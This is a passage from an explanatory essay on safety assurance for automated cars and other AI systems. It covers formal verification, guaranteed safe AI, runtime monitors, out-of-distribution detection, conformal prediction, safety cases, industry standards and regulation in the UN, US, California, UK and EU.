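Here $C(s,a)$ is the immediate cost of the advice. Suppose a near-collision has a cost of 1 and an alert has a cost of 0.01. If the chance of a near-collision is 2 percent without advice and 0.1 percent if the pilot climbs, the expected cost is 0.02 with no alert and 0.011 with a climb alert, so the system advises a climb. If the chance without advice were only 0.5 percent, the system would give no alert.

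The aircraft carries the resulting table of costs. In flight, the software estimates the current state, looks up the costs and gives the advice with the lowest cost. All the forecasting took place before the flight. ACAS X therefore supports the claim that developers need a world model, but not the claim that the finished system must contain one as a separate part.

Its developers tested the table in test flights and in a very large number of simulated encounters based on radar recordings of real traffic. In 2015 Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues proved in which positions each piece of advice is safe, given assumptions about how quickly and strongly pilots respond. They compared the results with the version of the table then in development and found cases where its advice conflicted with their theorem. Some conflict is unsurprising, because the table minimises an average penalty, while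 a proof has to cover the worst case.

A version for drones uses a table so large that researchers compressed it into neural networks. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of these networks. For example, they proved that when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a certain range of positions and speeds, the networks never report that the way is clear. Such a proof doesn't need a model of how aircraft fly, but without one it can't show that the networks' advice prevents a collision.

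A proof that assumes pilots follow TCAS's advice doesn't cover the 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, in which 71 people died. TCAS had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, but the first crew descended because an air traffic controller had told them to.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this kind of assurance to AI in general. They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a system that could do great harm, and compare the situation with bridge building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Their proposal, "guaranteed safe AI", has three parts:

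- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- **Verifier:** a procedure that proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

For an automated car, the specification could be a ranked set of traffic and safety rules. The world model would describe the rest of the car, other road users, the weather and the shape of the road. The driving network could remain unreadable, because the guarantee Dalrymple and colleagues propose depends mostly on the assurer's world model being trustworthy and does not require trusting the network.

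"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models by how much safety each would provide. Black-box simulators learned from data rank near the bottom, and the driving companies' video generators seem to belong in this group. Causal models that human experts have fully checked rank higher, and models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics rank above those.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. In *On a Formal Model*, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make a similar point about simulators. A simulator can predict one driving policy's crash rate almost perfectly and still be wrong about a new policy. The new policy might occasionally do something odd that confuses human drivers,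 and a simulator that doesn't include that confusion will miss the resulting crashes. Engineers would therefore have to validate the world model again for each new policy.

The other main objection is about scale. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades, and that people should be extremely sceptical of promises of strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. In Dalrymple and colleagues' own medical example, guaranteeing a diagnostic system's advice would require a model of the human body that captures the complexities of its normal working and its diseases. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by a co-author of the proposal, calls Dickson's and Hatfield-Dodds's critiques the two most substantive.

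Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If a policy is provably safe for $n$ steps according to the model, and the chance that the model is wrong is at most $\epsilon$ at each step, the policy is safe in reality with a probability of at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This is correct, but it requires a very accurate model. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 in an hour. With $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the guarantee holds for the whole hour with only 96.5 percent probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will demand no more than one death per billion hours of driving. To guarantee that through this formula alone, $\epsilon$ would have to be about 3 in 100 trillion, and no one could confirm such a figure for a model of other drivers. Most model errors wouldn't cause a crash, so the car may be much safer than the formula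 guarantees.

Another reply is that the model can allow a range of behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier can then check every possibility in that range. RSS already does this when it allows for the front car braking at any rate up to 8 metres per second squared. It is hard to choose a range that covers what people actually do but still lets the car move.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument doesn't help with cars, because a car can kill someone without planning anything complicated. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can challenge them. For example, a regulator can ask why RSS assumes braking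 of 4 metres per second squared, but would find it harder to question an assumption that exists only in a network's training data.

### The UK programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding a £59 million programme on these ideas, led first by David Dalrymple and now by Nora Ammann. The original plan, from early 2024, was to use advanced AI in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

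The plan has since changed considerably. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple said that general AI models were improving so fast that it was no longer worth training specialised ones for the programme. ARIA moved £18 million from that work into open-source tools that let many AI agents write and check proofs. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

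The programme's applications now focus on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* reports that eight new projects share £22 million and that a planned second round of funding for systems that act in the physical world won't go ahead. Earlier projects of that kind, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains, will run to completion. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

Ammann attributes the new focus partly to the urgency of AI-assisted cyberattacks, and also points to earlier success. In a US military research programme, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. It is also much easier to prove things about software than about traffic, because the rules of a programming language are written down, unlike those of a street. Success in cybersecurity would therefore be only weak evidence that the approach can work for cars. Ammann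 still hopes to extend it to transport and medical devices later.

### Monitors and backup controllers

A runtime monitor is a separate check that runs alongside a system and triggers a safe response when something breaks the monitor's conditions. With a good monitor, engineers can prove some properties of a car even if they can't analyse the network that drives it.

For example, a simple backup controller might be able to stop the car safely whenever the gap ahead is at least the RSS distance. Each time the network proposes an action, the monitor calculates whether the gap will still be large enough at the next check, a tenth of a second later. If it might not be, the backup takes over and brakes. Engineers then need to prove only that the monitor and backup work. *Slow Down, Move Over* similarly derives monitors from its formal model and uses them to measure how well a simulation agrees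 with the model.

A monitor should also check the assumptions behind the proof. On the wet road, it needs to detect that the car can no longer brake at 4 metres per second squared. If the monitor compares the braking the car commands with the braking it achieves, it may detect the problem only in an emergency. Rain sensors, or wheel slip during gentle braking, could give an earlier warning.

The backup has to work in the conditions that triggered it. If the monitor detects that glare has blinded a car's cameras, the car can't use them to pull over safely. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a backup with fewer goals and weaker assumptions about its surroundings than the main system. The response also has to be the right one. In the flooded-road recall, the car detected the water but only slowed down.

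### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Many monitors look for inputs unlike those in the training data. The simplest method raises an alarm when a classifier assigns a low probability to even its most likely answer. Shiyu Liang, Yixuan Li and R. Srikant improved on this in 2018 with ODIN, which makes small changes to each image that tend to raise the network's confidence more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones.

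ODIN's best-known result uses a threshold at which 5 percent of familiar images cause a false alarm. At that threshold, the simple method detected 65.3 percent of unfamiliar images and ODIN detected 95.7 percent. The images were small photographs of everyday objects, and the familiar and unfamiliar sets differed in many ways. Detection is harder when an unfamiliar object closely resembles a familiar one.

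A monitor with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would be useless in a car. If the camera takes ten images a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. To limit false alarms to one an hour, it could wrongly reject only one image in 36,000, but a threshold that achieved this would also let more unfamiliar images through. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they delayed braking to avoid needless stops.

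In 2020, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested a driving monitor that used a network trained to compress and reconstruct images from normal driving. The network reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, so a large error serves as a warning. In a simulator, the monitor predicted 77 percent of failures, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds in advance. That is long enough for many fallback manoeuvres, but the monitor missed nearly a quarter of the failures.

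### Error bounds from past data

Conformal prediction uses a record of past errors to set a limit on future ones. Suppose a car has predicted where 99 pedestrians would be one second later, and engineers have measured how far off each prediction was. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the 95th, which might be 0.8 metres. If the next pedestrian comes from the same population, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 95 percent chance of being no larger than 0.8 metres. The car can draw a circle of that radius around each predicted position and stay outside it.

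In general, with $n$ past errors and an accepted failure rate of $\alpha$, the limit is the error with rank

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The method works with any predictor, however bad, and needs no model of how people walk. A worse predictor simply gets a larger circle.

The guarantee assumes that new cases are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that every order of the cases is equally likely. This is a very simple assurer's model, and distribution shift breaks it. Suppose 90 percent of the recorded pedestrians are adults and the rest are children, and the prediction error stays within the circle 99 percent of the time for adults but only 59 percent of the time for children. The average is 95 percent, as guaranteed. When school lets out and half the pedestrians are children, the average falls to 79 percent. Even before the shift, the guarantee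 held only on average, and children had much less protection than adults.

Engineers would also need at least 999,999 past cases to get any finite limit for a target failure rate of one in a million. In 2021, Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method that keeps the long-run failure rate close to the target even when conditions change, by widening the limit after each miss and narrowing it after each success. But the method widens the limit only after a miss, and in traffic a single miss could be fatal.

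### When the world surprises the model

A car with a world model can use the model's own prediction errors as a warning. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, compare what the model expects before it receives the latest sensor data with what it believes afterwards. They call the difference surprise and measure it as

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,q(z \mid h, x)\;\|\;p(z \mid h)\,\big]$$

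Here $z$ is the model's description of the present scene, $h$ is its memory of the past, and $x$ is the new data. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and is zero when they are identical.

If surprise becomes unusually high in a system with several sensors, the monitor looks for the combination of sensors that produces the least surprise and ignores the others. With a single sensor, a related test rejects an image if the model's reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. The system then relies on its predictions until the images are usable again.

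Zollicoffer and colleagues tested this in CARLA and another simulator with faults such as glare, blocked views and delayed images. Agents with the monitor performed better than unmodified ones when up to five sensors failed, although at least one sensor always worked. In a separate test with a video generator, rejecting corrupted frames raised a quality score from 0.755 to 0.810. These results measure performance with the monitor, not how often it detects a fault or raises a false alarm.

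The threshold of five standard deviations does not determine the false-alarm rate either. If the errors followed a normal distribution, about one good image in 3.5 million would exceed the threshold. Without assuming a distribution, one can prove only that the rate is at most one in 26.

A more serious weakness of the multi-sensor method is that it can mistake a real hazard, such as a child running into the road, for a sensor fault, because both are surprising. Suppose the model assigns a 1 percent probability to a child being in the lane. The lidar detects a child and raises the probability to 90 percent, which gives a surprise of about 3.8. The camera misses the child and leaves the probability at 1 percent, so its surprise is zero. A monitor that picks the least surprising sensor would keep the camera and ignore the lidar. Zollicoffer and colleagues let designers mark some sensors as required,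 which could prevent this. They also suggest that a car that has rejected its sensor data should respond cautiously, for example by pulling over.

A monitor based on prediction error can detect only a disagreement between the model and the sensors, so it misses any mistake that both share, however confident the model is. If the model predicts an empty road and the cameras show one, the two agree even if a child is standing behind a van. Black ice that looks like wet asphalt also matches the model's predictions until the car brakes.

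Monitors that rely on a network's confidence have a similar problem. When a common type of classifier has two possible answers whose scores differ by $z$, its confidence in the higher-scoring one is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

When a network chooses between two classes, a difference of 1 between their scores gives a confidence of 73 percent, and a difference of 10 gives 99.995 percent. In 2019 Matthias Hein and colleagues proved that for a widely used type of network, this difference typically keeps growing as inputs move further from the training data. The network can therefore be most confident about inputs that are unlike anything in its training data.

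A second sensor that works on a different principle can catch some of these errors. If a camera and a radar each miss one obstacle in a thousand, and their misses are independent, both miss only one obstacle in a million. But if just 1 percent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss the obstacle, both miss at least one in 100,000, which is ten times as many. Engineers therefore need to know what makes each sensor fail before they can rely on the combination.

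## Safety cases, standards and approval

A proof or a monitor deals with particular ways a car can fail. Before a company takes the driver out of the car, someone has to decide whether the proofs, tests and crash records together justify it. The usual document for this decision is a safety case, which breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims and attaches evidence to each. A good safety case also lists the doubts that could defeat its argument, which safety engineers call defeaters.

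Strong evidence for one part of the argument can't make up for weak evidence for another. Suppose the main claim depends on four smaller claims that must all be true, and an assessor is 90 percent sure of each. If no two of the smaller claims can be false together, the assessor can be only 60 percent sure that all four are true.

### A safety case for closed freeway lanes

Suppose a company wants to run driverless cars on freeways, where its fleet will encounter 1,000 closed lanes a week. The numbers in this example are invented.

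The company claims that its cars will enter a closed lane less than once in 10,000 encounters, which is a limit of about one entry every ten weeks across the fleet. It also has to justify that target. For example, if one entry in 50 injured a road worker, a fleet at that limit would injure a worker about once every ten years.

The operational design domain is freeways with speed limits up to 65 mph, by day or night, in dry weather or rain, but not in snow or fog. It includes closures that road crews or police set up without notice. The argument has four parts:

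1. **Map:** Road authorities publish 90 percent of closures in advance, and the cars' maps mark those lanes as closed.
2. **Recognition:** The cars' sensors recognise the other closures at least 155 metres ahead, and miss no more than one in 1,000.
3. **Priority:** A car that knows about a closure stays out of the lane, even if the lane looks empty, unless it has to enter to avoid an imminent collision.
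4. **Recovery:** A car that enters anyway detects its mistake, slows to walking pace and requests help.

The distance of 155 metres is what a car at 65 mph needs to stop if it responds in half a second and then brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared. If the claims about the map, recognition and priority are true, the rate of entry is at most

$$0.1 \times 0.001 = \frac{1}{10{,}000}$$

Recovery doesn't make entries rarer, but it limits the harm they do.

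Waymo's June remedy had a similar structure. It also included better identification of planned closures and more remote assistance for cars that enter a construction zone. Waymo's cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn, so a safety case needs evidence that each measure works well enough.

To test recognition, the company switches off the closure data in its cars' maps. The table's last column gives the rate each result can establish with 95 percent confidence.

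| Evidence | Closures tested | Entries | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 10,000 unpublished closures, with varied cones, light and traffic | 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,290, if the simulator is accurate |
| Track | 200 closures built by a road crew | 0 | Fewer than 1 in 67 |
| Road, with safety drivers | 3,000 closures, of which 300 were unpublished | 0 | Fewer than 1 in 100 for unpublished closures |

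The road tests are weaker evidence than they appear. By the rule of three, 3,000 encounters without a car entering a closed lane would support a rate below one in 1,000, but road authorities had published 2,700 of those closures in advance. The claim about recognition concerns the other 300, which crews often set up in a hurry after a crash, with fewer cones. If the cars miss one in 100 of these unpublished closures, the fleet will enter closed lanes once in 1,000 encounters, which is ten times the claimed rate and which the road tests can't rule out. Only the simulation includes enough unpublished closures, so the safety case depends on whether the simulator is accurate.

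These tests leave other doubts. A safety driver who takes over early may stop the car from entering a closure, so engineers should count each takeover as a failure unless they can show that the car would have stayed out. The car may prioritize another hazard over the closure, as Waymo suspected in May. A crew may move its cones after the map is updated. Police traffic breaks close lanes without cones, so none of these tests covers them.

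The company and the regulator should also agree in advance on the signals that will end the approval. One entry into a closed lane while workers are present could be enough to stop freeway driving immediately. Three entries in four weeks could be another signal, because the chance of that many would be less than 1 percent if the claim were true. Other signals can appear before any car enters a closed lane. If the cars start recognising closures only when they are less than 155 metres away, or if the published data omit 20 percent of closures, part of the argument is false.

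### What a world model would add to the argument

An explicit world model would help most with checking what the car gives priority to. US federal guidance allows cones to stand up to 130 feet (40 metres) apart along a closed lane on a 65 mph road, so a car could easily drive between them. If the car's model marks the whole lane as closed, engineers can check for that mark in every test, and a monitor can reject any path that enters the lane. With an end-to-end network, engineers may only be able to count how often the car enters the lane, and may have less reason to expect the results to apply to new arrangements of cones. An explicit model also makes it easier to tell whether the car entered the lane because it missed the cones or because it gave something else priority.

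However, each of these benefits needs its own evidence. The developer has to show that the car marks lanes correctly and that its planner acts on the marks. In the Fail2Drive tests, TransFuser++ sometimes failed to act on what it had detected. If the argument also relies on forecasts, the developer has to show that they are accurate around roadworks, where people walk on the freeway and traffic merges in unusual places.

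Accurate forecasts may still not be enough for a safety case. In *What Today's “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, Zou (2026) explains that operational assumptions, limits on uncertainty and rules about acceptable behaviour often remain outside the model. For example, a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility, but an assurer needs to know the causal effect of worse visibility on safety.

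Zou, who works on safety assurance at the University of York, also warns that a simulator, a monitor and a safety case may each define the same boundary differently. In the freeway example, the simulator might never place cones more than 20 metres apart, while real crews place them 40 metres apart. The safety case could then cite 10,000 successful tests on "closed lanes" that include none of the layouts the cars will usually meet. Zou's article proposes structural causal world models to support this kind of reasoning, but doesn't test them.

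### Checking a simulator against the road

One way to validate a simulator is to recreate real tests in it. In the freeway example, engineers can copy the 200 track closures into the simulator and run the same software on them. The distance at which the car recognises each closure is more informative than whether it stays out of the closed lane. The real car always stayed out, so checking that the simulated car does the same isn't enough.

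| Conditions | Recognition distance in simulation | Recognition distance on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 220 m | 220 m |
| Rain, night | 200 m | 140 m |

If half the tests took place in each condition, the average is 210 metres in simulation and 180 metres on the track, both above the required 155 metres. But on wet nights the simulator overstates the distance by 60 metres, and the real car recognises closures too late. Perhaps the simulator's cones reflect headlights like new ones, while real cones are dirty. Engineers can correct this, but they then need new track tests, because they could adjust a simulator to match any 200 results without making it accurate elsewhere.

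Engineers can also check a simulator against known failures. If cars have driven between cones into a real road closure, engineers can run the old software in a simulation of that closure. If the simulated car stays out, the simulator is probably missing whatever caused the failure. The new software's success in the same simulation would then be poor evidence that the engineers have fixed the problem.

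These checks cover only the conditions and behaviour that engineers compare. A simulator could reproduce cones perfectly and still mispredict how the driver behind will react when the car brakes for them.

New United Nations rules on automated driving require makers to show that their simulations, track tests and road tests are credible, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. An amendment from June 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises, also requires them to document the purpose and limits of each set of simulation tools.

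### Restricting where the car drives

A company that can't show that its cars recognise closures on wet nights can keep them off freeways on wet nights. This can make a big difference without any improvement in the software. Suppose that 5 percent of encounters with closures happen on wet nights, when the cars enter one closed lane in 100, and that the rate is otherwise one in 20,000. The overall rate is

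$$0.05 \times \frac{1}{100} + 0.95 \times \frac{1}{20{,}000} \approx \frac{1}{1{,}830}$$

If the company excludes wet nights, the rate falls to one in 20,000. Restricting the operational design domain therefore substitutes for generalisation, because the developer no longer has to show that the car can handle the excluded conditions.

The developer still has to show that the car will stay out of the excluded conditions. If weather data miss one wet night in ten, the rate in this example is about one in 10,000, which is only just good enough. Restrictions work best for conditions that engineers can map or forecast, such as freeways and snowstorms, but they don't work for a traffic break because it can begin around a car already on the freeway. The car also needs somewhere safe to go when rain starts during a trip.

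Restricting a driving system is much faster than repairing it. Waymo's interim flood restrictions had reached every affected car by 20 April 2026, the day of the incident, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), but the company was still developing a full remedy in May. However, cars kept out of difficult conditions collect no data on them unless the company keeps testing in those conditions with safety drivers.

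### What the standards require

Engineers divide the work of assurance among several standards. The table applies each one to the freeway example.

| Standard | What it covers | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | A broken cable cuts off the camera | Hazards that arise when every part works as designed |
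| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards without a fault, from the limits of a design or from foreseeable misuse | A working camera can't pick out dirty cones in rain | How much of the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI components in road vehicles | The training images include too few closures at night | How to assure a particular kind of network |
| UL 4600 (2023 edition) | The safety case for an autonomous product | The argument omits traffic breaks | What level of driving performance is good enough |
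| York's AMLAS method (2021) | The safety argument for a machine-learning component | The cone detector's tests don't match its safety requirements | Whether meeting those requirements makes the whole car safe |

ISO 26262 grades each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how well the people involved could control it. For the most serious grade, the target is less than one random hardware failure that could cause the hazard in 100 million hours. In a driverless car, no one on board can take control, so developers can't count on a driver to reduce the risk.

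ISO 21448, which is more relevant to the dispute over world models, divides situations by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Engineers try to find unknown hazards through analysis and testing, and then reduce the known ones. The unknown hazards include much of LeCun's long tail of rare situations, and no standard can list them.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) covers AI in safety-related systems, including unsafe behaviour caused by inadequate output from an AI component. It identifies safety-related properties that developers can use to build an assurance argument, but ANSI notes that it doesn't cover specific methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the ISO document to an object detector, a convenient example because engineers can state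 what a detector should find and at what distance. An end-to-end driving network may have no separate object detector, so engineers would have to write requirements for its driving instead.

UL 4600 gives developers and assessors a long list of topics that a safety case should address, but lets developers choose their own arguments. It also calls for developers to track safety performance indicators, measurements that show whether the argument's assumptions remain true on the road. The minimum recognition distance in the freeway example could be such an indicator.

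AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) divides the work on a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. For the cone detector, developers would begin with the hazard of entering a closed lane and derive the 155-metre requirement from it. They would then show that the training data include the closures the car will meet, and test the trained network on data the training team hasn't used. The method works for a component with or without a world model.

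None of the five standards requires the car to contain a world model. They cover how the developer analysed hazards, chose data and planned for faults, as well as evidence of how the car behaves. All of this depends on an assurer's model of where the car will drive and what could go wrong there. A pure pattern matcher could meet the standards in principle, but its developer might need far more tests to show that it stays out of closed lanes.

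### Who gives permission

The United Nations has produced two sets of rules for automated driving systems, and their technical requirements are meant to match. One is a Global Technical Regulation. GlobalAutoRegs reports that 12 parties, including the United States, China, the European Union and the United Kingdom, established it by consensus on 24 June 2026. The regulation doesn't authorise any cars. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country is expected to start its own process to adopt some or all of the text, and has to give its reasons if it can't.

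The other is UN Regulation No. 185, which belongs to an older agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It wasn't yet in force at the end of 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on 30 July, and the draft will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object by late January 2027. The United States isn't a party to that agreement.

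Under the new rules, an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. To assess this, regulators rely mainly on the maker's safety management, its safety case and its monitoring of cars in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft didn't reduce this standard to a single performance measure. Gardner (2026), in *UN Automated Driving Regulation*, describes the approach as technology-neutral, so a maker can choose whether to build a world model into the car.

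The rules include a small assurer's model, in an annex to the draft that lists the behaviour to expect from pedestrians, cyclists and animals. The advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed defining animals as road users too, and some experts questioned whether cars would then have to respond to insects. The detailed guidance on simulation, safety cases and incident reporting was still a draft in mid-2026 (GlobalAutoRegs lists its contents). A separate UN reference document on AI in vehicles is due in June 2027.

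In the United States, a company doesn't need federal approval before it uses a driving system. Makers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, but no such standard tests how well an automated system drives. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Its letter about Waymo's flood recall requires eight quarterly progress reports followed by three annual ones. The agency has long encouraged makers to publish safety assessments, but it doesn't require or approve them.

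States decide whether driverless cars may use their roads, and California's rules are among the strictest. The version approved on 28 April 2026 requires a safety case, which must address at least 14 areas, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles can have outside experts review the safety case. The rules require the maker to show that its cars pose no "unreasonable risk" but don't define the term, so the department has wide discretion.

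California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the maker to specify an operational design domain and certify that its cars can't drive themselves outside it. The maker must test first with safety drivers and then without them, and for ordinary passenger cars it must log 50,000 miles at each stage before commercial service. Testing in stages limits how many people a bad system can endanger and gives the company time to find obvious faults. But 50,000 miles is far too little to measure crash rates. At the human rate in Waymo's benchmark, a driver would have about a five in six chance of covering that distance without an injury crash.

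California's DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, location and weather conditions after approval, according to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their fleets to leave within two minutes. Before lifting its freeway ban on Waymo, the department wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, CBS News reports. This requirement concerns the cars' behavior, so Waymo can meet it with any internal design that works.

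Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but the government planned to start the full authorisation system only in the second half of 2027. The Act requires an authorised car to be able to drive safely and legally without human monitoring. It also requires the government to publish safety principles that aim to make these cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised car drives. The Act also created separate permits for passenger services, which the government planned to offer before the rest of the system was ready.

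The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality and human oversight, but none of these duties requires a causal model, even for systems that recommend treatment. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. For emergency triage systems that aren't part of a regulated product, they now start on 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, although medical-device law already applies. Most of the high-risk duties don't apply to cars directly, but the European Commission has to take them into account when it writes rules for vehicle approval.

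### Testing a software update

A safety case describes a particular version of the software, so an update can make it out of date. Engineers first work out which parts of the argument the change affects. If they change only how the car responds after it has entered a closed lane, the earlier tests of object recognition may still be valid. If they retrain the network that recognises objects, its behaviour could change in any situation, and they need to repeat all the tests that depend on it.

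Even a limited change can affect other parts of a system. An engineer who tested only Waymo's new prediction method could have missed the school-bus failure, because the new method and an older rule together caused it.

Engineers can compare two versions of driving software by running both through the same simulated lane closures. Suppose each version enters three closed lanes in 10,000 tests. If the new version fails at three different closures, the update has fixed three faults and introduced three others, even though the totals match. The tests should also include closures the developers haven't used before, because otherwise they may improve the software only on the cases they know.

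The company can then release the update to a few cars before the rest. This will probably reveal frequent faults but will usually miss rarer ones. If 5 percent of the fleet in the freeway example receives the update, those cars will meet about 200 closures in four weeks. If the update makes them enter one closed lane in 100, there is an 87 percent chance of at least one entry in that time. If the true rate is one in 1,000, still ten times the claimed limit, the chance is only 18 percent.

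Waymo started returning its cars to freeways nine days after it began installing its June update. That was too little time to measure how often a rare failure happens on the road, so most of the evidence for the update probably came from simulation and other tests.

Legal requirements for re-testing vary by jurisdiction. Under UN Regulation No. 156, which covers software updates in general, makers must check whether an update affects anything that regulators have approved, and may need a new or extended approval if it does. US federal law requires no approval before an update, even when the update is the remedy for a recall. In California, a maker needs a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, from the level of automation to the days on which the cars operate. It must then submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary passenger cars, test for at least 25,000 miles. Waymo's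 fleet drives that far in about an hour, so the updated safety case has to provide nearly all the assurance.
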